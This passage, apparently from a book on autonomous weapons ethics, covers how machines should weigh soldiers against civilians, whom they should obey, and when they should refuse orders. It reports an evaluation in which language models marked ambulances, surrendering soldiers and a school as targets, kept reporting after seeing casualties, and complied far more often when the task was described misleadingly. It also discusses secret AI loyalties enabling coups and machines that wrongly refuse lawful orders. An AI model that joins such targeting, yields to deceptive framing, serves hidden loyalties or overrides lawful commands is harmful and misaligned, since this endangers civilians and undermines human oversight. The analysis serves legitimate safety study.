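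A protective objective doesn't produce revenge, because killing a villager after a soldier has died can't bring the soldier back or recover the points lost by his death. In Arkin's design for artificial guilt, one unexpected friendly casualty instead disarms the robot. But a machine trained to imitate soldiers could learn to take revenge from their behaviour after losses. A commander could produce something similar by raising the value the machine assigns to his soldiers' lives after every casualty, so that it accepted more civilian deaths in each later fight.

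Whether a weapon would hide its comrades' crimes depends on what its designers count as protection. If the objective covers only a comrade's survival, a court martial doesn't count as harm. If it covers his welfare in general, the machine has a reason to hide his crimes. Suppose that reporting a killing would prevent, on average, 5 points of later harm to people outside the unit and reduce the guilty soldier's welfare by 3 points. A machine that weighted everyone equally would report him, but one that gave its comrades double weight would keep quiet, because it would count his loss as 6 points.

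Designers must also specify which people the machine is to protect. A soldier's attachments change as he moves between units, and *Shared dysphoric experiences activate identity fusion, but not forever* (2025) reports that the bond formed by suffering together can fade. A machine's attachments would stay the same until somebody edited its software. If that software listed the members of a drone's first platoon by name, the drone would go on favouring them after the army had assigned it to another platoon.

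People can become attached to outsiders too. Up to 35,000 Europeans and Americans volunteered to fight Franco in the Spanish Civil War, as *Engaging in extreme activism in support of others' political struggles* (2018) notes. Designers could attach a machine to the civilians of one village, but it would then favour them over the people in the next village, who have the same legal protection. A limit on harm to any civilian would be better.

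### Two soldiers and three civilians

Suppose a gunman in a house has pinned down the platoon and will probably kill two soldiers. The drone can bomb the house, which would save both of them but kill three civilians inside. Let w be the number of civilian lives that the designers treat as equal to one soldier's life. Bombing gains 2w and loses 3, so it beats doing nothing when

2w > 3, or w > 1.5

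In this example, the drone can also lay smoke, which lets the platoon crawl away. This saves one of the two soldiers on average and harms no civilians. The table gives each action's score in civilian lives.

| Action | w = 1 | w = 2 | w = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lay smoke | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Bomb the house | −1 | 1 | 5 |

When w is 2, a drone that only checks whether bombing is better than doing nothing will bomb the house, while a drone that compares all three actions will lay smoke and will bomb only if w exceeds 3. Three people can therefore die because of the order in which software considers its options, and Arkin's governor has the same weakness.

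This weight is an attachment that changes whom the machine is willing to harm. A drone can be designed to protect soldiers without that change. The designers could tell it to save as many soldiers as possible, using only actions with an expected toll below half a civilian death. It would then lay smoke in all three columns. Placing a higher value on soldiers' lives might make it abandon more trucks or sacrifice itself for the platoon, but would never make bombing the house acceptable. However, if commanders count their own troops' safety as part of the military advantage, and the limit on civilian deaths rises with that advantage, the drone could again be permitted to kill civilians to save soldiers.

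The weight also affects what a machine does when it is unsure. In the earlier example of a man with something in his hands, waiting put only the robot at risk. If the man might kill a soldier instead, waiting risks the equivalent of w civilian lives, and the robot fires when

p > 1 / (1 + w)

That is 50 per cent when w is 1, 40 per cent when w is 1.5 and 20 per cent when w is 4. So the caution Arkin expects from robots doesn't extend to a robot guarding people, unless it can put itself between the man and the soldiers.

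### Whether a soldier's life may count for more

Asa Kasher, a philosopher, and Amos Yadlin, an Israeli general, argued in 2005 that a state fighting terrorists may sometimes put its soldiers' safety ahead of the safety of foreign civilians. They ranked the people the state must try to spare: its own civilians, then other uninvolved people in territory it effectively controls, then its soldiers, then bystanders in territory it doesn't control. They reasoned that a soldier is a citizen in uniform, often a conscript, and that the state needs a strong reason to endanger him. Kasher and Yadlin held terrorists responsible for the danger to the bystanders they fight among.

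In a 2009 reply in *The New York Review of Books*, the philosophers Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer argued that the ranking erodes the distinction between combatants and noncombatants, which is the main moral limit on how people fight wars. They held that because soldiers carry weapons and threaten others, they must accept some extra risk to spare people of any nationality who do neither. They imagined that Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, had seized an Israeli kibbutz. In one version its fighters are mixed in with Israeli civilians, and in others with foreign volunteers, foreign protesters or villagers from southern Lebanon. They argued that the Israeli army should take the same care in every version.

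Neither pair proposed a value for w. Kasher and Yadlin's ranking alone would make w infinite in territory outside the state's control, so the drone would bomb the house however many civilians were inside. But they also required harm to be proportionate, which sets a finite limit. Margalit and Walzer's argument suggests that w is no higher than 1 and probably lower, but still above zero, because they accepted a limit to the risks soldiers must take.

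Kasher and Yadlin are right that a state has special duties to the people it conscripts. It can meet many of them without harming anyone else, by giving its soldiers better armour, better training or a robot that enters a building first. Their argument is weaker when protecting a soldier means killing a bystander. A gunman may deserve the blame for firing from a family's house, but the family keeps its full claim to safety. Machines make it easier to meet Margalit and Walzer's demand that soldiers accept extra risk to spare civilians, because equipment can often be put at risk instead. The disagreement is still hard to resolve when soldiers are already under fire and have no smoke left for cover.

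Engineers can also use the kibbutz example as a test by running the same simulated scene twice, changing only the nationality of the civilians in the house. If the drone lays smoke for one group and bombs the other, its designers have given it a preference that Margalit and Walzer reject, whether or not anyone specified it numerically. A drone that treats both groups equally could still have a very high w, so engineers must also vary the number of civilians in the house.

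Governments have made similar trades. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025) attributes the firebombing of Tokyo and the atomic bombing of Hiroshima to fear that more Americans would otherwise die in the Pacific. It doubts that law or "moral algorithms" could have stopped the attacks once leaders thought them necessary. A limit in a weapon's software restrains a commander only while his superiors keep it in place.

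### Soldiers who grow fond of their robots

People can also become attached to machines. Julie Carpenter, a researcher at the University of Washington, interviewed 23 American military bomb-disposal specialists for a study she completed in 2013. They described their robots as tools, but many had named them, and some felt angry or sad when an explosion destroyed one. They told her these feelings didn't affect their decisions, though Carpenter wondered whether such attachment could affect what happens on the battlefield.

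People are poor judges of their own motives, so her interviews can't settle that. Her subjects also steered their robots by remote control. A robot that acted by itself and had dragged a wounded friend to safety might inspire a stronger bond. Soldiers might then hesitate to send it towards a bomb, or risk their lives to recover it. Either would defeat the purpose of using a machine in a person's place.

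In *Does K-2SO Deserve a Medal?*, Maurer imagines a squad robot called Joe that carries supplies, stands guard, translates and tells dirty jokes. Joe can't suffer, disobey or quit. Maurer asks whether soldiers would put themselves in danger for Joe. He leaves the question open, but points out that their training stresses loyalty to the group rather than any particular human quality in its members. A soldier who has learned never to leave a fallen comrade may apply the rule to Joe without considering whether it fits.

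If Joe can't suffer, its loss is no reason by itself to risk a life, though the squad may still need the medical supplies it carries. Designers can make soldiers less likely to risk their lives for Joe's sake by leaving out features such as telling jokes, which it doesn't need in order to recognise and carry a wounded soldier. But a friendly manner may help soldiers use Joe confidently, so an army would have to weigh this against the chance that somebody dies trying to save it.

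### A witness in the squad

Joe also records and transmits everything the squad does. Arkin proposes putting robots in human units partly because they could monitor everyone's conduct objectively and report violations. He suggests that their presence alone might prevent some violations. Given the survey answers about reporting comrades, an army might want such a witness because it wouldn't share the squad's reasons for silence. Arkin reports no trial of the idea, so its effect on real units is unknown.

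A robot that reports soldiers' misconduct could easily damage their trust. Soldiers who expect it to report them may leave it behind, block its cameras or stop talking freely near it, and they would then lose its protection. Units with something to hide are the most likely to do this. But a full recording can clear a soldier of a false accusation, which might persuade others to accept being recorded.

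The reporters whom Wong and colleagues interviewed are a rough human parallel, since they too lived with soldiers and reported what they saw. One said that soldiers were suspicious of him until he had shared their dangers and hardships. Another, who had felt like "a spy" in the 1991 Gulf War, said he could work better in Iraq because the soldiers trusted him. But nearly all the reporters became emotionally close to the people they covered. After a serious incident in one unit, a reporter found the brigade commander's reasons for withholding some information convincing, partly because he already liked and trusted him. The commander may have been right, but a witness to a possible crime shouldn't agree to withhold information out of friendship.

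A robot could protect the squad and still record its conduct independently if designers kept the two functions apart. One system would decide how to protect the soldiers, and a separate recorder would store evidence that neither the squad nor the protective system could edit. The army could tell soldiers in advance what the recorder keeps and who may see it. It might release recordings only when someone has fired a weapon or a civilian has been hurt, so that personal conversations and complaints about officers stayed private. Soldiers would have more reason to keep such a robot with them than one that sent everything to headquarters, but investigators would not get recordings of soldiers planning a crime they had not yet carried out.

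## Whom the machine should obey, and when it should refuse

A squad robot that stores evidence for investigators serves them as well as the squad. The designers of any autonomous weapon have to decide whom or what it should serve, because orders can conflict and some are illegal. They could choose its operator, its commander, the chain of command, the government, the constitution or the law. Whichever they choose, someone may seize or impersonate that authority, or its rightful holder may act unlawfully.

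### From the operator to the law

A drone that obeys its operator is the easiest to build, but an enemy who captures the controls has a working weapon. Designers can require a cryptographic key, which makes theft and impersonation harder but doesn't stop an operator from using the drone to settle a private grudge.

If the drone is loyal to the operator's commander, she can cancel the operator's order. But it will also follow her into a mutiny, and if she dies, nobody can redirect it. Designers can tie its loyalty to her post instead so that her successor inherits it, but then anyone who takes over the post by force inherits it too.

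In a chain of command, a general can overrule a colonel who turns against the state. Several officers can also share control of a weapon, so that one stolen key isn't enough. Suppose an enemy has a 1 per cent chance of stealing any one officer's key during a campaign, and each officer is out of contact 10 per cent of the time. If a drone needs one particular officer's key, there is a 1 per cent risk that the enemy can command it, and it lacks orders 10 per cent of the time. If it needs keys from any two of three officers, the risk falls to about 0.03 per cent, and it lacks orders only about 3 per cent of the time. These figures assume that thefts and absences are independent, but a spy could steal all three keys at once if one computer stores them, and a general who has joined a coup may command all three officers.

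Loyalty to the government keeps the drone out of quarrels between generals, but it fails when the government breaks the law. A president who cancels an election and orders troops to clear the streets still holds the genuine keys used to authenticate orders, so the order would pass authentication with no sign that anything is wrong. Rebels who seize the defence ministry may also hold genuine keys.

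Unlike a commander, a constitution can't be kidnapped and has no password to steal, but someone has to interpret it, and a coup leader can try to control the interpreter. If the drone relies on the defence ministry's lawyers, a coup leader who controls the ministry can have them issue an opinion that protesters are enemy fighters. The constitution also may determine who is the rightful president, but the law of armed conflict determines whom a drone may attack.

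Armies usually combine these loyalties. American officers swear to support the Constitution, while enlisted soldiers swear to support it and also to obey the president and their officers. Designers could copy the enlisted oath, so that the drone takes its orders from the chain of command and its limits from the law. They would still have to decide what the drone does when a genuine order breaks the law.

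### Thompson at My Lai

On 16 March 1968, American soldiers of C Company attacked the Vietnamese village of My Lai after faulty intelligence reported an enemy unit there. They found mostly old men, women and children, and killed between 175 and 500 people. Probasco and Jang (2025) retell the massacre in *Military AI* to ask whether a machine could have interrupted it, as one helicopter crew did.

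Hugh Thompson, the pilot, saw the killing from above and landed several times to help the villagers. He confronted Lieutenant William Calley, who told him to mind his own business. Thompson then went to fetch civilians from a bunker and told his crew to shoot the American soldiers if they fired on him or the villagers.

Few others did anything comparable. Some men in C Company refused to shoot, but they didn't stop those who were shooting, and the Army later tried to cover up the massacre. Thompson was better placed to refuse than those men, because he could see more of the village, belonged to a different unit, and had an armed crew who backed him. The massacre shows that most of the people present can fail to stop a crime, though one case can't establish how often soldiers refuse unlawful orders.

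Calley said at his court martial that he had followed orders, and the court convicted him anyway. Under American military law, obedience is no excuse if a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known that the order was unlawful. Designers could apply this standard to drones. A drone would then refuse to shoot unarmed villagers but carry out an order whose legality lawyers might dispute, such as an attack on a bridge that soldiers and civilians both use. Refusals would be rare, but an unscrupulous commander could exploit the doubtful cases.

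### Obedient machines and coups

A would-be dictator needs many people to cooperate. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) point out that soldiers, police and officials may refuse to join an illegal seizure of power, and that workers can make the seizure less profitable by resisting. A leader who replaces these people with machines that always obey no longer has to persuade people in those jobs to cooperate.

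In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn that leaders could openly deploy AI systems loyal only to them. Someone could also build a secret loyalty into a system that appears to serve the whole state. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI for itself and use it to plan a coup.

The protection human soldiers provide depends partly on how independently they decide whether to obey. Suppose a coup needs ten battalions, and each has a 20 per cent chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten obey is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. If the battalions are instead made up of robots that always obey, the chance is 100 per cent.

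Now suppose that all ten robot battalions run the same AI model, which has a 20 per cent chance of recognising the orders as illegal. Copies of one model that receive the same order will probably make the same decision, so the chance that all ten obey is about 80 per cent. To match the human battalions, the model would need about an 89 per cent chance of refusing. An army could restore some independence by buying separately trained models from different developers, much as Matei and Bertino wanted several routines to judge each decision. The human figure is probably too hopeful, though, since real commanders watch one another and may join whichever side seems to be winning.

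Obedient machines can also prevent coups. A drone that obeys an elected government won't help a colonel overthrow it. Hill and Gerras (2024), two professors at the US Army War College, expect totalitarian governments to want military AI partly because their own soldiers may one day challenge them. Machines that obey the leader make it harder for the army to revolt but easier for the leader to seize power. In a country whose generals have often overthrown elected governments, such machines might protect democracy until an elected leader turned against it.

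### Law-following AI

O'Keefe and colleagues propose machines that would resist both kinds of coup. A law-following AI works loyally for its principal, the person or body it serves, but refuses to break the law for them. They contrast it with an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when breaking it might harm its principal. A henchman ordered to fire on a protest would consider whether anyone could trace the attack to its principal. A human soldier has a further reason to hold back, because a court can send him to prison.

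Their example of the danger is set in a prison. A prisoner needs medicine every day for a month to save his eyesight. He insults a guard, so the warden forges a doctor's note that stops the medicine, permanently damaging the prisoner's sight. The prisoner could sue a human warden, and the state would probably pay the damages. But if the warden is an AI and the state has strong legal immunity, he has no remedy. He can't sue the AI because the relevant American statute covers only persons, he has no case against the medical staff because the AI deceived them, and the state is immune.

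O'Keefe and colleagues want to give AI agents a general motive to obey the law instead of coding each legal rule separately, as in Arkin's ethical governor, because language models can already read laws and reason about them with some reliability. They consider the central parts of criminal, constitutional and tort law more important than niche rules. They are also open to letting an agent take some actions that may turn out to be illegal. The agents would have legal duties but need not have rights.

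Anyone who wanted to deploy an agent in government or other high-stakes work would first have to show that it follows the law. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, stress that the agent must do so even when told not to. A government could instead ban AI agents from official work. O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that this would be wise, because the government would lose the benefits of automation, it might need trusted AI to supervise other AI, and foreign rivals might not adopt the same ban.

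Most drones now in use couldn't follow the law in this sense. A recogniser trained on pictures of trucks can't interpret the Geneva Conventions, so any refusal would have to come from a larger model that passes on the orders, or from fixed rules like Arkin's. Even for a large model, the law of war would be hard to apply. Schieman identifies three difficulties: rules differ in kind, their terms vary in meaning, and applying them takes what he calls global reasoning. A man with a rifle beside the road could be a soldier, a policeman or a farmer guarding sheep, and the drone's camera image may not show which.

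O'Keefe and colleagues admit that the law sometimes permits immoral acts and occasionally requires them. They still prefer law to a separate set of moral values because democratic enactment gives it legitimacy. That justification fails once a captured legislature has legalised repression. A machine that followed only the latest statute would then enforce that repression, so its designers would have to rank the constitution and international law above statutes.

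The proposal is still at an early stage. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) examines its legal foundations and technical feasibility. More than forty scholars discussed it at a workshop in August 2025, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarise their ideas without claiming a consensus.

### Ten unlawful orders in 10,000

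A machine that can refuse orders will sometimes refuse lawful ones. If an army's machines receive 10,000 orders, 10 of them unlawful, and refuse 90 per cent of the unlawful orders and 1 per cent of the lawful ones, they will make 9 correct refusals and about 100 wrong ones. When an officer knows only that a machine has refused an order, the chance that the refusal is wrong is therefore about eleven in twelve.

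Wrong refusals outnumber right ones because unlawful orders are so rare in this example. Even if the system caught all ten unlawful orders, the proportion would barely change. For half of all refusals to be right, the system could wrongly refuse only about 0.09 per cent of lawful orders, or one in 1,100.

Whether an army could tolerate the higher rate depends on what each mistake costs. Let C be the harm from carrying out an unlawful order and c the harm from wrongly refusing a lawful one. Refusals do more good than harm when

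9C > 100c

so an unlawful order must do more than about 11 times as much harm as a wrong refusal. A massacre easily passes this test if a wrong refusal only lets a truck escape. If the truck carries a rocket launcher that will fire on an infantry platoon, a single wrong refusal may cost thirty lives.

The tolerable rate of wrong refusals also differs between weapons. The Phalanx system has seconds to destroy a missile approaching a ship, and a wrong refusal could let the missile sink the ship. Shooting down a missile is almost always lawful, so the system would hardly ever need to refuse. A system that assigns targets in a city usually has more time and far more opportunities to do wrong, so its commander might accept one wrong refusal in a hundred.

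The machine would block far fewer lawful orders if it halted and asked a second officer instead of refusing outright. Suppose the officer approves 95 per cent of the lawful orders it has stopped and, by mistake or under pressure, 10 per cent of the unlawful ones.

| What the machine does | Unlawful orders blocked, out of 10 | Lawful orders blocked, out of 9,990 |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys every order | 0 | 0 |
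| Refuses without appeal | 9 | 100 |
| Halts and asks a second officer | 8 | 5 |

The second officer answers about 109 questions, or one for every 92 orders. He must be independent of the person who gave the order, because a commander who wants a massacre will confirm his own order. Asking the second officer also takes time, so he will approve some lawful orders too late for them to be useful.

These rates describe ordinary mistakes, but a determined commander can get unlawful orders past the machine more often. If each rewording of an order has an independent 10 per cent chance of being accepted, he has a 52 per cent chance of succeeding within seven attempts. He could also split the crime into steps that each look lawful, by telling one machine to seal off a village and another to treat anyone who leaves it as hostile. Nobody would notice the pattern unless the machines shared a record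 of past orders and refusals.

### Halting, asking and reporting

Thompson did much more than refuse. Probasco and Jang imagine a "Thompson drone" flying over a future My Lai and describe three roles it could play. As a tool, it would have a narrow task such as relaying pictures. As a coach, it would recommend which goal should come first, for instance by telling the soldiers that the people in front of them were unarmed and urging them to stop firing. As an enforcer, it would leave them no choice, for example by threatening to shoot. If the drone reported the local commander to headquarters, the soldiers would be less free to ignore it than if it only gave advice, but freer than if it threatened force.

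Probasco and Jang don't advocate giving machines the enforcer's role, though they note that a coach might fail to prevent a massacre. Calley ignored Thompson's objections, and a future commander could ignore a drone or shoot it down. But a drone that enforces the law may kill its own soldiers by mistake, whereas wrongly withholding fire leaves them without help. At the error rates in the example above, an enforcer would be wrong in eleven of every twelve interventions.

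To refuse an order, the machine could therefore stop the weapon, tell the person who gave the order which rule the order breaks, and pass the question to the second officer. It would also store a record for an authority outside the chain of command. It shouldn't lie, sabotage other equipment or stop people from switching it off. This keeps refusal compatible with corrigibility and with the off-switch game, in which a machine unsure of its own judgement has a reason to leave people in control. Officers could still replace the machine with another weapon or a human crew, but doing so would take time, require further cooperation and leave evidence.

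Stopping isn't always safe. An uncrewed ambulance that halts in the road endangers its patient, and in the prison example, withholding medicine was the unlawful act. During a coup, machines that freeze may help whichever side gains from delay. Designers therefore need to choose a fallback for each task. A robot guarding a parliament, for instance, might keep the building's doors shut but lock its own weapons until a court decides who may command it.

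Reports also have to reach someone who can act on them. If they go only to the commander's superior, anyone who controls the chain of command can suppress them. Controlling a court, an independent inspector and a legislative committee all at once would be harder. Sending reports by radio might reveal the machine's position or give an enemy useful information, so the machine may have to store them encrypted until it returns to base.

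### Full obedience, empowered AI and pacifist AI

Supporters of full obedience to lawful command think that a weapon shouldn't judge its superiors' orders. Officers and military lawyers would check each order before it reached the machine, and they would answer for their decisions in court. This avoids wrongly refused orders and keeps the elected government in control of the army. But it offers little protection when the people in the chain of command are the ones breaking the law. A limited power of refusal gives the army a second safeguard in those cases, provided that it can tolerate some wrong refusals.

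Hill and Gerras want to give machines more independence. They use "empowered military AI" to mean systems that make lethal decisions themselves. They argue that people tire, forget and become emotional, and that future battles will move too fast for a person to approve each action. They quote Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force: "If the human is in the loop, you will lose." They expect Russia and China to build such systems anyway, because both have shrinking workforces and fear falling behind the United States. They therefore want the US to test rigorously whether machines can outperform human experts, and to negotiate arms control from a position of strength.

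Their position allows for legal limits, since they count empowered systems without safety controls among the worst possible outcomes. But if a battle is too fast for a person to approve a strike, it is also too fast for a second officer to answer the machine's question about that strike. A refusal would then have to rest on the machine's judgement or on rules that designers set beforehand. The tests they propose would also miss the problem of loyalty if those tests measured only fighting skill, because a machine could beat every human commander in a simulated battle and still follow a dictator's orders.

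Some critics of military AI would like it to resist war altogether. Salvaggio (2026), in *America's First War in Age of LLMs Exposes Myth of AI Alignment*, sketches a pacifist language model that would avoid euphemisms, question the assumptions behind a request and refuse to make violence easy to think about. He worries that ordinary models make war seem reasonable, both to the generals who plan it and to the public. Developers would have to train the pacifist model on deliberately selected texts. But he calls such a model "almost completely implausible" because of the political and economic pressures on AI companies, and he notes that governments can override a company that objects.

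A model that refused every military request wouldn't take part in a massacre or a coup, but it also wouldn't help a country resist an invasion or warn a commander that the building he means to bomb is a school. An army could also replace it with one that complies, unless every capable supplier made its models refuse too.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) publicly disagreed over which military uses of Claude the company could exclude. The Pentagon was already using Claude for work such as intelligence analysis and operational planning. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), said the company had been the first leading AI developer to put its models on the government's classified networks.

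Anthropic accepted every lawful national security use of its models except mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The company said the Pentagon would contract only with companies that accepted "any lawful use" and removed their safeguards for those two cases, TechInformed reported. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) objects to mass surveillance of Americans as a violation of fundamental rights, and to fully autonomous weapons on the grounds that current models are too unreliable. The second objection could lapse as models improve, and Amodei had offered to work with the Pentagon on making such weapons more reliable, according to Transformer.

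The Pentagon threatened to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk" or to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to gain broader authority over its products. DW reported that Amodei called these threats contradictory, since one treated Claude as a security risk and the other as essential to national security. O'Brien (2026), in *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands*, reported that the company faced a deadline of Friday, 27 February, but wasn't walking away from negotiations.

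On the Friday, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he was directing the Pentagon to make the designation, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Anthropic received the formal letter on 4 March. The Next Web (2026) reported that defence contractors would have to certify that they didn't use Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, argued that the designation couldn't restrict contractors' other uses of Claude, because the statute requires the least restrictive means of protecting the supply chain. He called it legally unsound and said the company would challenge it in court, but offered to keep supplying Claude at nominal cost while the military moved to other systems. Salvaggio cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that military officials had consulted Claude about targeting within hours of Trump's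 order.

Hours after Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI said it had reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. One term barred the use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". OpenAI said it would keep its models in data centres, so they couldn't run aboard a weapon that had lost its connection. The models could still handle the earlier steps of an attack from there. OpenAI also promised human control where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires it. But the Pentagon's directive permits autonomous weapons and requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly told staff that the company doesn't get to make operational decisions.

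Anthropic's exceptions went further than the law. A law-following AI wouldn't refuse to control an autonomous weapon merely because it was autonomous, so it could in principle work under the Pentagon's "any lawful use" condition. One argument for that condition is democratic, since voters can remove a government but not a company's chief executive. Another is that commanders need to know their tools will work in a war. Amodei accepted that operational decisions belong to the military, but he considered the two exceptions limits on broad areas of use. A supplier can also reasonably decline to sell a product for a purpose it believes the product can't yet serve safely.

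### What Claude's constitution covers

A contract limits what a customer may do with a model, but it doesn't determine how the model responds to an illegal order. Anthropic covers that in Claude's constitution, a document describing the values and behaviour it wants its model Claude to have. The version published in January 2026 has a few absolute prohibitions, including one on helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate military, economic or societal control. The document compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, and requires Claude to refuse such help even when Anthropic asks for it. Claude may object openly, but it shouldn't use lies or sabotage to resist correction by people with legitimate authority over it.

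This doesn't establish that a military version of Claude would refuse to join a coup. The constitution applies to Anthropic's general-access models, and it says that some of the company's specialised models don't fully fit it. Amodei's February statement mentioned custom models for national security customers, and the constitution doesn't specify which of its rules they follow. The absolute prohibition also covers only extreme seizures of power. Whether Claude refused to help with a massacre in one village would usually depend on its more general judgement about harm.

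Whoever can retrain a model may be able to remove its refusals. The White House memorandum requires "steerability", which a lawful government could use to correct a weapon that refused too many lawful orders. But a captured government could use it to make the weapon obey unlawful orders. A state could reduce this danger by requiring the military, the developer and a body outside the executive to approve any change to a weapon's refusal rules. It would need a similar check on purchases, since a leader who couldn't retrain his weapons might buy more obedient ones.

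## Whether training produces the intended motive

Anyone who approves a change to a weapon's refusal rules needs to know what the retrained weapon will do. This is hard to predict because, whatever motive designers try to train, they have to infer from the weapon's behaviour in tests whether it has that motive. A test exposes a wrong goal only if it includes a situation in which the wrong goal and the right one would lead to different behaviour.

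### Following the wrong convoy

*Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) describes a hypothetical surveillance drone whose task is to identify and track enemy movements. Once deployed, it begins to follow humanitarian aid convoys, which it treats as suspicious, while neglecting real military threats and disrupting the delivery of aid. The paper doesn't explain how the drone learned this goal, but an invented set of training data shows one way it could happen.

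Engineers training a drone to track enemy vehicles collect 10,000 video clips near the front and correctly label every vehicle as enemy or civilian. In these clips, enemy vehicles always travel in columns and civilian vehicles always travel alone. The drone could therefore learn to track enemy vehicles, as intended, or to track any vehicles that travel in a column.

| What the drone meets | If it learned "enemy vehicles" | If it learned "columns" |
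|---|---|---|
| Enemy column (in the clips) | Follows | Follows |
| Lone civilian car (in the clips) | Ignores | Ignores |
| Aid convoy (not in the clips) | Ignores | Follows |
| Lone enemy truck (not in the clips) | Follows | Ignores |

The engineers train the drone on 8,000 clips chosen at random and test it on the other 2,000. Colijn and Podar describe this kind of random split as common practice. Testing on unseen clips can reveal whether the drone has merely memorised its training clips. But the test clips come from the same stretch of front, so the drone scores 100 per cent whichever goal it has learned. Even if ten of the 10,000 clips showed an aid convoy, only about two would be in the test, and a drone that followed any column would still score 99.9 per cent. If the army then moved it to a region where aid agencies ran a fifth of all columns, a fifth of the columns it followed would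 be carrying food and medicine.

Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in CoinRun and found that the agent had learned the wrong goal. The engineers could run a similar test by filming aid convoys and lone enemy trucks, but first they have to guess which features the drone may be relying on. Colour, speed, spacing, dust and time of day may all coincide with the label "enemy" in the clips. Ten such yes-or-no features have 1,024 combinations, and the clips may cover only a handful.

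The drone's mistake could also be perceptual. If it can't tell an aid convoy from an army column, it needs more training images. If it can tell them apart but still follows both, its goal is wrong, and the engineers need to change what they reward. Either fault puts the people in the convoy in the same danger, but engineers who misdiagnose it may spend months improving the drone's image recognition when the problem is in the reward.

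Even a drone that has learned the right goal can become unreliable. Colijn and Podar point out that conditions change during a long war, for instance when soldiers start to wear different uniforms. They conclude that nobody can reliably control autonomous weapons. This goes too far for the simplest ones, since a commander can send a drone that hunts radar transmitters to an area where only the enemy has any. Their conclusion is more convincing for a weapon that must work in many places and interpret what people are doing there.

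### Language models as target selectors

A large language model is trained on a lot of text about ambulances, aid convoys and surrender, so it might seem less likely to learn such a crude goal. In *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), Geby Jaff and Anthony Ozerov of the American evaluation company Vals AI describe asking such models to help find targets. They tested 14 models in three settings, according to CNews' *ИИ-модели OpenAI, Anthropic и Google при тестировании наводили дроны на скорую* (2026).

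In the first setting, the researchers built a computer-generated scene of a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine, with trenches, villages, soldiers, civilians, journalists and medics. They saved views from almost 200 camera positions and asked the models to draw boxes around military targets. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 marked at least one target in 73 per cent of its responses, Claude Opus 5.5 in 71 per cent, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, in 79 per cent, according to NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing*. IBTimes UK's *Claude's Terrifying Drone Warfare Weakness Revealed* gives 36 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 6 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

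These rates measure willingness rather than error, because many of the views did contain soldiers and armoured vehicles. But the models also made errors. In example frames that Vals AI published, Opus 5.5 drew boxes around ambulances, medical staff and about 14 civilians in a single scene. Several models marked surrendering soldiers. Vals AI says that models often made such errors, but individual frames don't establish the rate.

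In the second setting, a model looked through pictures from an observer drone and reported whether people were visible. If it reported people, the researchers then showed it the same place after an air strike. Most models kept reporting. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote in its reasoning that the scene seemed to include casualties, then continued, "that's fine, just report." Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra refused after several steps.

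The third setting used real satellite pictures of Minab in Iran, where an elementary school stands next to a military complex. An American strike hit the school on 28 February 2026 and killed more than 150 civilians, most of them children. Opus 5.5 marked the school as a target in 22 of 32 trials. With so few trials, the true rate could be from about 51 to 82 per cent, and the result concerns only one site. As IBTimes UK notes, the experiment doesn't show that Claude played any part in the real attack.

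When the researchers asked plainly, OpenAI's three models never marked the school, but they usually refused or returned an empty list, so this doesn't mean they recognised it as a school. When the researchers gave a misleading account of the task, the models marked the school in up to 41 per cent of trials. The same technique raised GPT-6 Astra's rate on the drone pictures from 6 to 92 per cent, and Sonnet 5.5's from 36 to 82 per cent. No automatic filter blocked any of the requests.

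A model that complies after being given a misleading account may still have the intended motive and simply be easy to fool, since a model that wants to avoid helping to kill people has no reason to refuse if it believes that nobody is at risk. The aftermath pictures are better evidence of motive, because the models that carried on had just seen that people died after their reports. The school is harder to interpret, because Opus 5.5 may have mistaken it for part of the military complex.

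Anthropic's models did not behave as it says it wants them to. It called the results "not acceptable", and rules it announced on 8 October bar customers from using Claude to build targeting software or to weaponise drones. Yet over the previous year, NDTV reports, the share of responses to the satellite pictures that marked at least one target rose from 6 per cent for Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, to 92 per cent for Opus 5.5. Jaff and Ozerov link the rise to the constitution Anthropic published in January 2026, which they say lacks the earlier version's emphasis on peacefulness.

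That explanation is plausible but untested. A developer changes many things between two versions of a model, including its ability to find small objects in a picture. Over the same period, the rate for xAI's Grok fell from 44 to 13 per cent, so models don't simply become more willing as they improve. Anthropic could test the explanation by training two otherwise identical models, one on each document.

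Vals AI did not measure whether the models chose targets accurately, followed the law of armed conflict or would work in a real weapon. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) proposes measures that come closer to testing whether a model follows that law. They include how often a model playing a commander attacks civilian targets and targets with both civilian and military uses, and the average and maximum civilian harm it tolerates.

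Such large models can't yet guide most drones directly, but the researchers warn that someone could already use one to label battlefield footage for training a small onboard recogniser. If the large model labelled ambulances as targets, the recogniser would learn to identify them as targets too, and it would still pass a test whose answers came from the same model.

### Language models in nuclear crises

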